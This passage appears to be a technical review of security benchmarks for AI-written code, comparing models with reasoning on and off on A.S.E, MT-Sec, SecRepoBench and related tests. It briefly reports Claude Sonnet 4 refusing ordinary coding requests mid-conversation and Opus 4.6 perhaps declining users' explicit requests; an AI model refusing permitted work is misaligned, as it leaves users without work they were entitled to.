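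The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so stronger models added to the list could explain part of the rise. Of the four types of flaw, only cross-site scripting improved noticeably, from a pass rate of 15% to 18%. If all four types count equally, that adds less than one point to the average, compared with the reported six. Vonk also found that the October pass rates for the four types average 50.4%, below the headline figure of 62%.

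The July figures have the same problem. The pass rates for the four types (87%, 83%, 15% and 12%) average 49%, but the headline pass rate is 56%. Each type has 20 tasks, so the two numbers should match if they cover the same models.

Log injection stayed at about 12% to 13% throughout 2026. To avoid it, a model has to notice that a value came from a user and trace it to where the program writes it to a log. The average has barely moved as thinking has become standard, although careful reasoning should in principle help with this. Veracode's averages do not show whether individual models do better on these tasks at higher effort. Running Opus 5.5 at several effort levels would test that.

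## Claude with and without thinking on two security benchmarks

In 2025, researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off on two security benchmarks. Thinking slightly lowered the model's security score on A.S.E but slightly raised the share of answers that were both correct and secure on MT-Sec. In A.S.E, the model writes a patch for an existing project, which is checked with static analysis, without running the code. MT-Sec runs functional and security tests. On A.S.E, thinking lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score the most, mostly because of patches that failed basic checks before the security check.

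### How A.S.E scores a patch

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the 120 tasks in *A.S.E* from real vulnerabilities in web projects. They narrowed more than 100,000 vulnerability records to 40 flaws that static analysis tools could find in the lines changed by the official fix. To these they added 80 variants with renamed functions or reorganized code, so that a model could not simply recall the published version. The flaws are SQL injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting and command injection. Half the tasks are in PHP, and none is in C or C++.

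For each task, the researchers cut out the vulnerable code, a median of 18 lines, and put a placeholder in its place. The model receives this file, a description of what the missing code should do, the project's README and some related files. It has to answer with a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with unchanged lines that show where they belong. Here is an invented example:

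```diff
@@ -12,3 +12,4 @@
 def search(db, word):
-    PLACEHOLDER
+    sql = "SELECT * FROM posts WHERE title = ?"
+    return db.query(sql, [word])
 def show(post):
```

The first line means that three lines of the old file, starting at line 12, become four lines in the new one. If the model miscounts or copies an unchanged line wrongly, the standard tool, `git apply`, rejects the whole patch, even if the new code is good.

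The quality score counts patches that apply and pass basic checks, such as a syntax check. It does not show whether the code works, because no tests run it. The researchers then scan the project with static analysis rules written for that vulnerability, and count an answer as secure if the rules find fewer vulnerabilities than before. A patch that does not apply is not scanned, so it counts as a security failure too. The security score therefore resembles secure-pass@1, but with a much weaker test of correctness.

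Each model attempts every task three times, and its stability score is higher when the results are consistent, even if they are all failures. The overall score is 0.6 × security + 0.3 × quality + 0.1 × stability. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.36 on both security and quality but 98.91 on stability, which accounted for 9.9 of its 10.2 overall points.

### Claude's A.S.E scores

Lian and colleagues tested three Claude models with and without thinking. The last column of the table is security divided by quality, or the share of usable patches that counted as secure under the rules. The paper does not report this figure.

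| Model | Thinking | Security | Quality | Stability | Overall | Security ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 46.72 | 91.58 | 75.00 | 63.01 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 44.65 | 89.85 | 72.92 | 61.04 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 34.78 | 92.37 | 85.65 | 57.14 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 34.10 | 76.81 | 74.22 | 50.92 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Off | 31.95 | 85.82 | 77.91 | 52.71 | 0.37 |
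| Claude Opus 4 | On | 30.70 | 79.84 | 77.98 | 50.17 | 0.38 |

All three models scored lower on security and overall with thinking on. Lian and colleagues conclude that thinking can make code less secure, possibly because it leads models to write more complex code.

The security differences are too small to support that conclusion. They equal about 2.5 tasks out of 120 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.8 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Opus 4. Because 80 of the tasks are variants of the other 40, the test provides less evidence than 120 unrelated tasks would. If thinking had no effect, all three differences would still be in the same direction about one time in four.

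Sonnet 4's overall score fell by 6.2 points, of which quality accounts for 4.7, stability for 1.1 and security for 0.4. One of its failed patches shows how a safe query can still lose points. The task was to write a database search without an SQL injection flaw. With thinking on, Sonnet 4 wrote a query that keeps the user's text separate from the command, which is the standard defense. But the patch pointed to the wrong lines of the file, so it did not apply. As printed, it also tries to delete the old query, which the benchmark had already replaced with the placeholder. A.S.E scored the answer as a failure on both quality and security.

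Sonnet 4's failure rate on the quality check was 15.6 percentage points higher with thinking on. If the additional failing answers had all passed the check but contained insecure code, the security score would have stayed at 34.10. If they had all passed and been secure, it would have been 49.7. So at equal quality, thinking could have changed the security score by anything from a drop of less than one point to a gain of about 15 points.

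### What dividing by quality can hide

Among patches that passed the quality check, 38% of Sonnet 4's were secure with thinking off and 44% with thinking on. The shares for the other two Claude models barely changed. Thinking may not have made Sonnet 4's code safer, because the patches that passed may have come from easier tasks.

This share can be misleading, especially for weaker models. It is 83% for Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 48% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. But only a third of the small model's patches passed the quality check. Those that passed may have been for easy tasks or may have contained code that did very little, which A.S.E has no functional test to catch.

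Among the separately trained Qwen3 models from July 2025, the two larger Thinking versions did worse on both measures:

| Qwen3 size | Quality, Instruct | Quality, Thinking | Security ÷ quality, Instruct | Security ÷ quality, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.17 | 44.43 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 30B | 72.89 | 56.21 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 235B | 82.08 | 46.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Failed patches do not fully explain the security loss of the 30B and 235B Thinking versions. Their usable patches were also secure less often, though this may be because the models were trained differently.

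The main results also include a model listed as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the name of an original hybrid model, with and without thinking. Thinking raised its security score from 3.34 to 9.42 and its quality score from 7.27 to 15.60, which contradicts the pattern in the Claude results. Fewer than one patch in six was usable in either mode, so these scores mostly measure how well the model handled the format.

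The same is probably true of o3. Its quality score of 0.36 means only about one answer in 280 passed the basic checks, yet on MT-Sec it wrote correct and secure code for 48.4% of single prompts. Non-reasoning models can also have trouble with patches. GPT-4.1 scored only 16.46 on quality in A.S.E, but 44.0% on MT-Sec's single prompts. Comparing A.S.E's thinking and non-thinking groups as a whole would add another problem, because A.S.E puts Gemini 2.5 Pro in the non-thinking group while MT-Sec labels it a thinking model.

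### Static rules compared with real exploits

Even when a patch applies, static rules can misjudge it. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its new benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Each task has functional tests and a working exploit. Six models, including GPT-5.4, wrote code under 19 conditions, which mostly differed in what other project code the models could see. Of the programs they wrote, 28,984 passed the functional tests. The researchers scanned each of these with static rules and ran the exploit against it.

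| | Exploit failed | Exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| No static warning | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static warning | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The rules and the exploit gave different results for 36.8% of the programs. The rules missed 40% of the programs that the exploit broke and flagged 27% of those that withstood it. The exploit broke 63% of the programs that the rules did not flag. The rules alone would class 48% of the working code as secure, but only 24% withstood the exploit.

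The exploits are also an imperfect standard, because some of the 1,901 flagged programs may have flaws that the exploit did not trigger. The researchers wrote three variants of each exploit for 40 tasks, and these variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original.

The rules passed 73% of the programs that withstood the exploit and 40% of those that did not, so they would hide much of a real difference between thinking on and off. If one mode's working code were secure 12 percentage points more often, and the rules made errors equally often in both modes, they would show a gap of only about 4 points. If thinking leads a model to add checks that look protective but do not work, the rules would make thinking look better than it is. Yu and colleagues found a similar bias when they compared ways of choosing project code to show the model, with static analysis favoring methods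 whose output merely contained defensive patterns.

A.S.E's own error rates may be lower. Its rules target one known vulnerability per task, while the rules in CASE-Bench cover a general type of flaw. CASE-Bench also includes 65 memory safety tasks, a type that A.S.E leaves out.

A.S.E's lack of functional tests may matter more. Yu and colleagues included A.S.E's method of choosing project code among their 19 conditions. With that method, code from the six models passed the functional tests in 59.7% of attempts, but it both passed the tests and withstood the exploit in only 12.4%. The Claude models' security scores on A.S.E were between 31 and 47. The tasks and models differ, but code that does not work probably inflates A.S.E's scores. Yu and colleagues ran reasoning models at their default settings, so CASE-Bench does not show how thinking affects these results.

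### How MT-Sec tests a conversation

In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) started with 792 existing tasks that have both functional and security tests. About half are Python functions from the SecCodePLT collection. The rest come from BaxBench and ask for the server side of a web application in one of six languages.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task as three conversations, each with three prompts:

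- In expansion, the user asks for a simple version and then adds features.
- In editing, the user changes earlier instructions.
- In refactoring, the user asks the model to reorganize code it has already written.

One task asks for a function that runs system commands chosen by the user. In the expansion version, the function first runs commands without arguments, then with one argument and finally with any number. In the editing version, the user asks for one fixed command and later changes their mind. The final program has to meet the original requirements, so the original tests still apply. Three security experts checked all 2,376 conversations, and the researchers rewrote those that failed.

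The conversations are harder than single prompts, and the difficulty seems to come from building on earlier instructions and code, not just from the added length. In a control experiment on the Python tasks, the researchers replaced the first two prompts with unrelated requests. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 58% of these modified tasks correctly and securely, about the same as its 56.8% on single prompts. It solved only 38.7% of the expansion tasks.

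### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MT-Sec

The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. "Correct and secure" is the same as secure-pass@1. The secure share of working code is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| | Correct and secure, off | Correct and secure, on | Correct but insecure, off | Correct but insecure, on | Secure share, off | Secure share, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 43.3% | 44.7% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 77% | 80% |
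| Expansion | 29.0% | 30.2% | 12.9% | 13.9% | 69% | 68% |
| Editing | 36.4% | 39.0% | 14.2% | 13.2% | 72% | 75% |
| Refactoring | 40.7% | 44.7% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 78% | 79% |

On single prompts, almost the same share of programs worked with thinking off (55.9%) as with it on (55.8%), but slightly more of them were secure with thinking on. Across the three kinds of conversation, an average of 38.0% of programs were both correct and secure with thinking on, compared with 35.4% with it off.

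The single-prompt gain of 1.4 points is about 11 tasks out of 792, which could easily be chance. It would be significant in an exact McNemar test only if at most about 25 tasks (3%) had different results in the two modes, and far more than that usually change between runs.

The gain of 2.6 points in the conversations is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how independent the conversations are. Suppose 18% of them had different results in the two modes. If all 2,376 were independent, the gain would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But each task appears in three conversations. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the gain would be only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. Rawal and colleagues do not report a significance test for this comparison.

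The researchers capped Claude's thinking at 4,000 tokens, which may have limited any benefit. They also used a temperature of 0 for models without thinking and a higher one for models with it, so thinking was not the only change.

### Python functions and web applications

The gain was larger on the Python functions alone. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct-and-secure rate on single prompts rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, a gain of about 23 tasks out of 400. More of the programs worked (69.5%, up from 65.6%), and a larger share of the working ones were secure (77%, up from 73%). The 23-task gain would be significant in a McNemar test unless more than about 30% of the tasks had different results in the two modes.

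The overall average rose by only 1.4 points, so the result on the web applications must have fallen. The published averages imply a drop from about 39% to 36%, which is around 12 tasks and could be chance. They also imply that fewer of the applications worked with thinking on (about 42%, compared with 46% without it), while the share of working applications that were secure hardly changed.

More careful code can fail a functional test. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares code written for BaxBench tasks with and without explicit security requirements. In one set of runs, adding the requirements made the model fail six tasks that it had passed with no mention of security. In four of them, the new code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password of five. If thinking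 makes Claude add similar restrictions, it could lower the functional score in the same way. Rawal and colleagues did not examine this.

### Other models with both modes

Rawal and colleagues write that models with thinking consistently perform better, and their Qwen3 results support this. They ran the same weights in both modes. With thinking on, the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B models all produced code that was both correct and secure more often on single prompts, by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points. In one example, the 8B model with thinking on kept a security rule that it had dropped with thinking off.

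Their Gemini results do not support it. The table shows correct-and-secure rates on the Python tasks for three models tested in both modes.

| Model | Thinking | Single prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 47.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 53.5% | 38.9% | 45.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 45.8% | 41.9% | 43.1% | 48.6% |
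| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 52.5% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off | 52.8% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 53.2% | 34.9% | 47.8% | 55.4% |

Claude scored higher with thinking than without it on all four kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost seven points on single prompts but lost more than five on expansion tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost eight. With thinking on, the share of expansion programs that were correct but insecure rose from 16.0% to 16.5% for Flash and from 11.2% to 18.2% for Pro, so Pro's loss came mostly from working code that was less often secure. The paper does not explain these losses.

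Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on also refused requests partway through a conversation in 2.7% of cases, and o3 did so in 0.8%, although no model refused when the task came in a single prompt. In one conversation, Sonnet 4 agreed to write a function that evaluates arithmetic safely, but refused when the user extended the task to running Python scripts under the same safety rules. A refusal counts as a failure, so it lowers the correct-and-secure rate without producing any insecure code. Rawal and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4 with thinking off, so its refusals may be unrelated to thinking.

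### How the answer format affects the score

Models normally write complete programs in MT-Sec, but Rawal and colleagues also tested patches. In the editing conversations for the Python tasks, they had six models write a full program after the first prompt and only changes to it after that.

| Model | Correct and secure, full programs | Correct and secure, patches |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.1% | 37.7% |
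| o3 | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 42.9% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.1% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 39.4% | 29.7% |

Every model did worse with patches, but o3 declined the least, so a general inability to write patches can't explain its near-total failure on A.S.E. The cause may be A.S.E's exact patch format, or its larger projects may make it harder to place a change correctly.

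With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patches lowered security even in code that worked, so patches that failed to apply explain only part of the loss. The share of programs that worked but were insecure rose from 19.0% to 22.4%, and the secure share of working code fell from 67% to 57%. Dividing A.S.E's security score by its quality score therefore does not remove the whole effect of the patch format.

The format can reverse the apparent effect of thinking. On expansion tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.4% with thinking and 41.9% without when it wrote the code directly. Inside Aider, a coding agent that edits files, it scored 19.5% with thinking and 7.0% without. The score without thinking was low because Aider often could not apply the model's edits. When the model rewrote the whole file instead, still without thinking, the score rose to 31.7%. If the test had used only Aider's default edit format, thinking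 would have appeared to improve security greatly, though most of that gain might have come from edits that were easier to apply.

Formatting may have affected MT-Sec's main results too. The averages imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved almost none of the web applications from single prompts, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved around a fifth. The two models did about equally well on the Python functions, the other half of the benchmark. Such a large gap on only one half suggests that the software could not read Gemini's answers, though Gemini may really be weak at building applications.

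A.S.E could separate these effects by having Claude return only the missing code in both modes and inserting it at the placeholder automatically. If Sonnet 4's quality score with thinking then rose to match its score without thinking, the patch format would be the cause of the gap. Any remaining difference in security would be easier to attribute to the code.

### Tests of newer Claude models

The Claude models in both benchmarks date from 2025, and few security tests cover a newer one in both modes. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* cites a BaxBench result of 56% correct and secure for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on, and reports 61% in its own run. Neither figure measures the model with thinking off. The paper's run used only 28 tasks, and by the paper's calculation, a comparison of that size would detect a 12.5-point gain only about 14% of the time.

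Some failures of newer models may also have little to do with how much they reason. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Claude Fable 5 copied the original project's code word for word, including the vulnerability, more often than any other model. Other attempts by Claude Fable 5 failed because Anthropic's content-safety system rejected them.

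*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tested a newer Claude model, Opus 4.6, with thinking on and off. The model wrote infrastructure code, the files that tell a cloud provider which servers, storage and networks to set up. Three static analysis tools scanned the files, and Shaw divided the number of warnings by the number of resources each file defined. With thinking on, this rate was 13.2% lower on 60 simple tasks (p = 0.012). It was 14.2% lower on the complex tasks, but with only 31 pairs of files to compare, that difference was not significant (p = 0.176).

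The result for simple tasks is weaker than its p-value suggests. Shaw also compared all the models and modes in pairs and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found no significant difference between Opus 4.6's modes. The median rate fell only from 4.00 to 3.83 warnings per resource, so a minority of files with many warnings may account for much of the fall in the average. The temperature also differed between the modes, at 0.2 with thinking off and 1.0 with it on. Only about a third of the files from the leading models were valid for the cloud services they described.

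The prompts make the result harder to interpret. In 43 of the 60 simple tasks, the user asked for something insecure, such as a server with its remote login port open to the internet. Fewer warnings on those tasks could mean that Opus 4.6 more often declined to do what the user asked. The comparison is still fair, as Shaw argues, because both modes received the same prompts, but it does not show whether the model was writing safer code or following instructions less closely.

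Opus 4.6 also did very little thinking. It set its own reasoning length, and its median trace was 29 tokens on simple tasks and 151 on complex ones, where the files were more than 18,000 tokens long. Twenty-nine tokens is about one sentence, so the experiment shows little about the effect of long reasoning on the same code.

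## Memory safety in C and C++: SecRepoBench and related tests

SecRepoBench covers C and C++, the languages in which memory errors matter most. Reasoning models lead its ranking, but it does not test any model with thinking both on and off. Researchers tested Claude both ways on A.S.E and MT-Sec, but neither benchmark contains any C or C++. The closest comparison of a single model with thinking on and off comes from a test of finding errors in finished C programs. Qwen3-32B recognized 69% of the memory-unsafe programs with thinking on and 39% with it off.

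### How SecRepoBench tests a completion

For the version published in April 2026, Shen and colleagues built 318 tasks from 27 open-source C and C++ projects. They started from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found. They kept those where the official fix changed a single function and at least one of the project's own unit tests ran that function. They checked the second condition by adding a print statement to the function and looking for its output when the tests ran.

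The researchers then cut out the region that the fix had changed. When a fix added only a short check, they also removed some neighboring code, because a gap of exactly that size would reveal that a check belonged there. GPT-4o drafted a description of the missing code, and the researchers edited out anything specific to security. They also renamed one local variable in each task, because models may have seen these projects in training. Some answers matched the developers' code exactly before the renaming, but the researchers found no exact matches afterwards.

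A model used alone receives the description, the function with the gap, and the five project functions that a text search ranks as most relevant. The prompt does not mention security. The code counts as correct if it passes every unit test that the developers' fixed version passes, and as secure if the compiled project does not crash on the OSS-Fuzz input that once crashed it. The sanitizers also let this test catch memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, according to *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that also draws on OSS-Fuzz.

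Whether a test finds memory errors depends heavily on the input. Mahmud and colleagues ran sanitizers on the ordinary inputs they used for functional testing. Of the 764 model-written C++ programs that passed all their tests, only 14 (1.8%) triggered a sanitizer. In SecRepoBench, more than a quarter of the working code from every model used alone fails the security test. The models and programs differ, but SecRepoBench also picks places where a developer has already made a dangerous mistake and uses an input known to expose it.

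### The missing check in Hunspell

One SecRepoBench task comes from Hunspell, a spell checker. The developers' fix compares an index with the size of a word before using it to read from the word. OpenAI's o3 left out this comparison when it worked alone. It also left it out inside the OpenHands agent framework, where it could read the rest of the project, and that version passed the unit tests. This invented function has the same kind of flaw:

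```cpp
bool letter_at(const std::vector<char> &word, size_t i, char c) {
    return word[i] == c;
}
```

If `i` is too large, the function reads past the end of the word, much like the array search shown earlier. The safe version replaces the second line with `return i < word.size() && word[i] == c;`, which returns false without reading the character when `i` is out of range. Both versions return the same result at every valid position, so a unit test can reveal the difference only if its input leads the program to an invalid one.

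Shen and colleagues examined the failures of o3 in OpenHands, their setup with the highest secure-pass@1. When its code worked but was insecure, the most common reason was a missing check of this kind, followed by a check that the model wrote incorrectly. Other programs allocated buffers of the wrong size or used memory before initializing it.

### Results for models used alone

Of the 29 models that Shen and colleagues tested alone, nine of the top ten are reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.1, in sixth place. GPT-5 leads with a secure-pass@1 of 39.3%. In tenth place, o1 solved 75 tasks correctly and securely, just two more than Qwen3-Coder in eleventh.

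The table shows nine of the models. The last column is secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1, a calculation that does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Reasoning model | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| o3 | Yes | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 43.4% | 27.7% | 64% |
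| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 48.1% | 27.4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 34.3% | 23.9% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder | No | 41.2% | 23.0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39.6% | 22.6% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 27.4% | 16.4% | 60% |

Qwen3-Coder beats Qwen3 235B by 6.6 points, even though only Qwen3 235B reasons. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of a model's reasoning matters, but Qwen3-Coder's specialized training in programming is at least as likely to explain the gap. Qwen3-Coder solved 131 tasks, compared with 87 for Qwen3 235B, but a slightly smaller share of its working code was secure.

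GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on every measure. It produced 125 working solutions that were secure and 47 that were not, compared with 88 and 50 for GPT-4.1.

The DeepSeek pair is harder to interpret. R1 solved fewer tasks than V3 (109 against 126), but more of its solutions were secure (76 against 72) and far fewer were insecure (33 against 54). So 70% of R1's solutions were secure, compared with 57% of V3's. Part of this gap could come from differences in which tasks each model solved. Suppose V3 solved the same 109 tasks as R1 plus 17 harder ones, and all 17 of those solutions were insecure. Then 72 of V3's 109 solutions on the shared tasks would be secure, or 66%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 4.

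R1 may also have written more cautious code that worked less often. Including code that failed the unit tests, R1 passed the security test on 136 tasks and V3 on 112. But R1 had only four more solutions that were both correct and secure, so most of its lead of 24 came from code that failed the unit tests. Such code can avoid a crash by rejecting too many inputs or doing too little.

Across all 29 models, the secure share averages 65% for the 12 reasoning models and 58% for the other 17. The groups overlap. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, has a lower secure share than the average for non-reasoning models.

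### What else differed between the groups

The two groups contain different models and used different sampling methods and token limits. All models could write up to 3,072 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at medium effort, and the other reasoning models had 8,000 additional tokens for thinking, so the amount of thinking also varied within the reasoning group.

These limits could have cut R1 off while it was still reasoning about hard tasks. That would explain why it solved fewer tasks than V3, and it would mean that the tasks R1 did solve were easier. Shen and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or whether the 3,072-token limit included reasoning for OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's own limit on total output does.

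Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could all run with thinking off. Running each one again without thinking would have given a better comparison, because the weights and the 318 tasks would have stayed the same.

Results from web programming cannot substitute for results on C and C++, because the models rank differently. o3-mini does better than DeepSeek-V3 on BaxBench, which tests web applications, but worse on SecRepoBench. GPT-5's secure-pass@1 is 53.8% on BaxBench, more than 14 points above its SecRepoBench score.

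The thinking setting doesn't explain changes between model versions either. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of short functions that runs each program on an attack input, and collected 100 answers per task from each model. For most models, C had the highest vulnerability rate of the five languages. The newest models from OpenAI and Google had become worse at avoiding some memory and integer errors, even though they all reason. DeepSeek's models produced more code that was both correct and secure from V3 to V4 Pro, although the researchers ran them all without reasoning.

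### Gains from agent frameworks

Agents improved correctness more than security. Shen and colleagues tested 15 combinations of a model and an agent framework. On average, pass@1 was 18.3 points higher than for the same models alone, and the share of tasks that passed the security test was 14.5 points higher. For GPT-5 in OpenHands, pass@1 rose by 25.5 points and the security pass rate by 4.7. The researchers conclude that agents seem to prioritize working code over secure code.

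That conclusion is too broad, because the security figure includes code that does not work. Among working solutions, the share that was secure rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, though in two of them by less than half a percentage point. GPT-5 in OpenHands was one of the four exceptions. The largest rise was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Aider framework, from 60% to 81%. The model added checks for out-of-bounds reads and initialized memory, but it also made unnecessary changes, and 21% of its code did not compile.

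### Finding and repairing memory errors

A model that reasons before it answers can check its draft for errors, but this helps only if it recognizes them. In *SecureMind*, Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models find and repair memory errors. They count seven of the ten as reasoning models, but their list shows only three that reason while answering: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shen and colleagues class Gemini 2.0 Flash as a non-reasoning model.

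The detection test has about 16,000 samples made from 1,078 programs, mostly in C and C++. Each program appears in its original form and in 14 altered versions, with changes such as renamed functions or extra comments. Half the programs contain a flaw, so guessing would be right about half the time. R1 was right 52.0% of the time when the prompt simply asked whether the code had a memory-related vulnerability.

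The models did best on double frees, in which a program frees the same block of memory twice. Up to 65% of their double-free warnings were correct, compared with 34% for buffer overflows. Wang and colleagues suggest that a double free follows a visible pattern, while an overflow often depends on user input and indirect memory access. Superficial features could also mislead a reasoning model. When the researchers renamed a copying function in a safe program from `strcpy` to `vulnerable_strcpy`, R1 called the program potentially vulnerable and cited the name.

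In the repair test, the models tried to fix 23 real flaws. Each model made ten attempts with each of ten prompts, and a repair counted if any of the ten attempts passed both a static analysis check and the project's own tests. This standard is much easier to meet than getting the repair right in a single attempt.

| Model without reasoning | Flaws repaired | Reasoning model | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
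| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.0% | DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | o1 | 37.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% |

Because the test has only 23 flaws, R1's lead over V3 is just a third of a flaw per prompt, and o1's lead over GPT-4o is fewer than two. The Gemini pair shows the opposite result, but the researchers estimate that Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a much smaller model. Only o1 repaired a flaw in the chat program ZNC that appears after a long chain of function calls. No model repaired any of the nine flaws that required changes to several functions.

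Changing the prompt had a larger effect than switching between R1 and V3. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that named the type of flaw left the average success rate at 25%. A prompt that listed concrete steps, such as initializing memory and keeping every write within the buffer, reached 33%. Shaw also found little benefit from a general instruction to reason. On simple infrastructure tasks, a step-by-step prompt lowered the rate of security warnings by 1.3% (p = 0.238), while turning thinking on lowered it by 13.2%.

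More detailed reasoning prompts may improve detection. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) used 593 vulnerabilities from large C and C++ projects such as the Linux kernel. When a prompt asked models to reason and then verify their conclusion, the share of unclear answers fell from 20.3% to 9.1% and accuracy rose. Some of that gain may reflect more definite answers, since an unclear answer cannot be correct.

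### Missed edge cases

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) examined why models overlook memory errors. They took 500 tasks with known answers from a competition for program-checking tools. In 100 of them, the model has to decide whether a C program is memory-safe, and half of those programs are not. The researchers first tested 14 models without switching thinking on. False alarms were rare, but several models missed most of the real errors. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, recognized 98% of the safe programs and 47% of the unsafe ones.

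In one run, the 14 models together missed 273 memory-safety violations. Claude Opus 4.7 read their answers and assigned a cause to each failure:

| Cause | Missed violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the edge case that triggers the error | 186 | 68% |
| Found the error but dismissed it | 77 | 28% |
| Reasoned incorrectly | 8 | 3% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

A model that misses an edge case typically follows the program's normal execution without considering the input that breaks it. A model can also notice an error and dismiss it. In one program, a command writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, noticed the mismatch but accepted it because the extra byte would still fall within the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables.

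The percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand and Opus 4.7 was itself one of the 14 models. Still, the low number of reasoning mistakes is encouraging for thinking mode. If a model fails because it never examined a case, a longer analysis gives it more chances to examine it.

Longer analysis doesn't always reach the right case, however. One program in the test searches an array of N elements for the first zero:

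```c
for (i = 0; a[i] != 0; i++)
    if (i >= N) break;
```

If the array contains no zero, `i` reaches N. The loop then reads `a[N]`, which is outside the array, before the check on the next line can stop it. Qwen3-8B classified this program as safe in all eight attempts, four with thinking on and four with it off. The reasoning in a published trace covers the array being on the stack and nothing having been freed, but not how large the index can become. The same model detected the error after extra training on records of program errors.

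### The same models with thinking on and off

Bayer and colleagues also ran two Qwen3 models in both modes. The table shows the share of faulty programs that each model recognized, averaged over four runs. Each type of error has 50 faulty programs.

| Type of error | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 39.0% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 24.5% |
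| Integer overflow | 52.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| Program may never end | 88.5% | 95.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% |
| Program can reach a forbidden call | 55.0% | 77.5% | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| Unsafe access by parallel threads | 49.5% | 74.5% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| All five types | 56.9% | 77.8% | 49.4% | 48.0% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B recognized about 15 more of the 50 memory-unsafe programs. A difference that large would be significant in an exact McNemar test no matter how many programs changed in each direction. The model recognized about the same share of safe programs in both modes (97.5% with thinking off and 98.0% with it on), so the gain did not come from a greater overall tendency to call programs unsafe.

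For Qwen3-8B, the gain on memory safety was fewer than three programs, which could be chance. With thinking on, it did worse on two other types of error, and its overall detection rate barely changed. Thinking may help only models capable enough to use it, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

The experiment probably understates the benefit of thinking. Both modes used a prompt with instructions to go through the code step by step, so the model could reason in its visible answer even with thinking off. With thinking on, the trace and answer together had to fit into 8,192 tokens. Across the study's thinking runs, which include specially trained versions of Qwen3-8B, 9% to 45% of responses gave no usable verdict, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Both modes also used a temperature of 0, whereas Qwen3's developers use 0.6 with thinking on.

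The gain may also not carry over fully from judging code to writing it. The judging prompt named memory safety and explained what counts as a violation. In SecRepoBench, the model is only asked to complete a function and isn't told to look for a bad index. The programs in the judging test were also short, at under 400 lines. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B recognized only 5% of the memory-unsafe programs longer than 100 lines, and the paper doesn't report the figure with thinking on.

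### No same-weights test of written code

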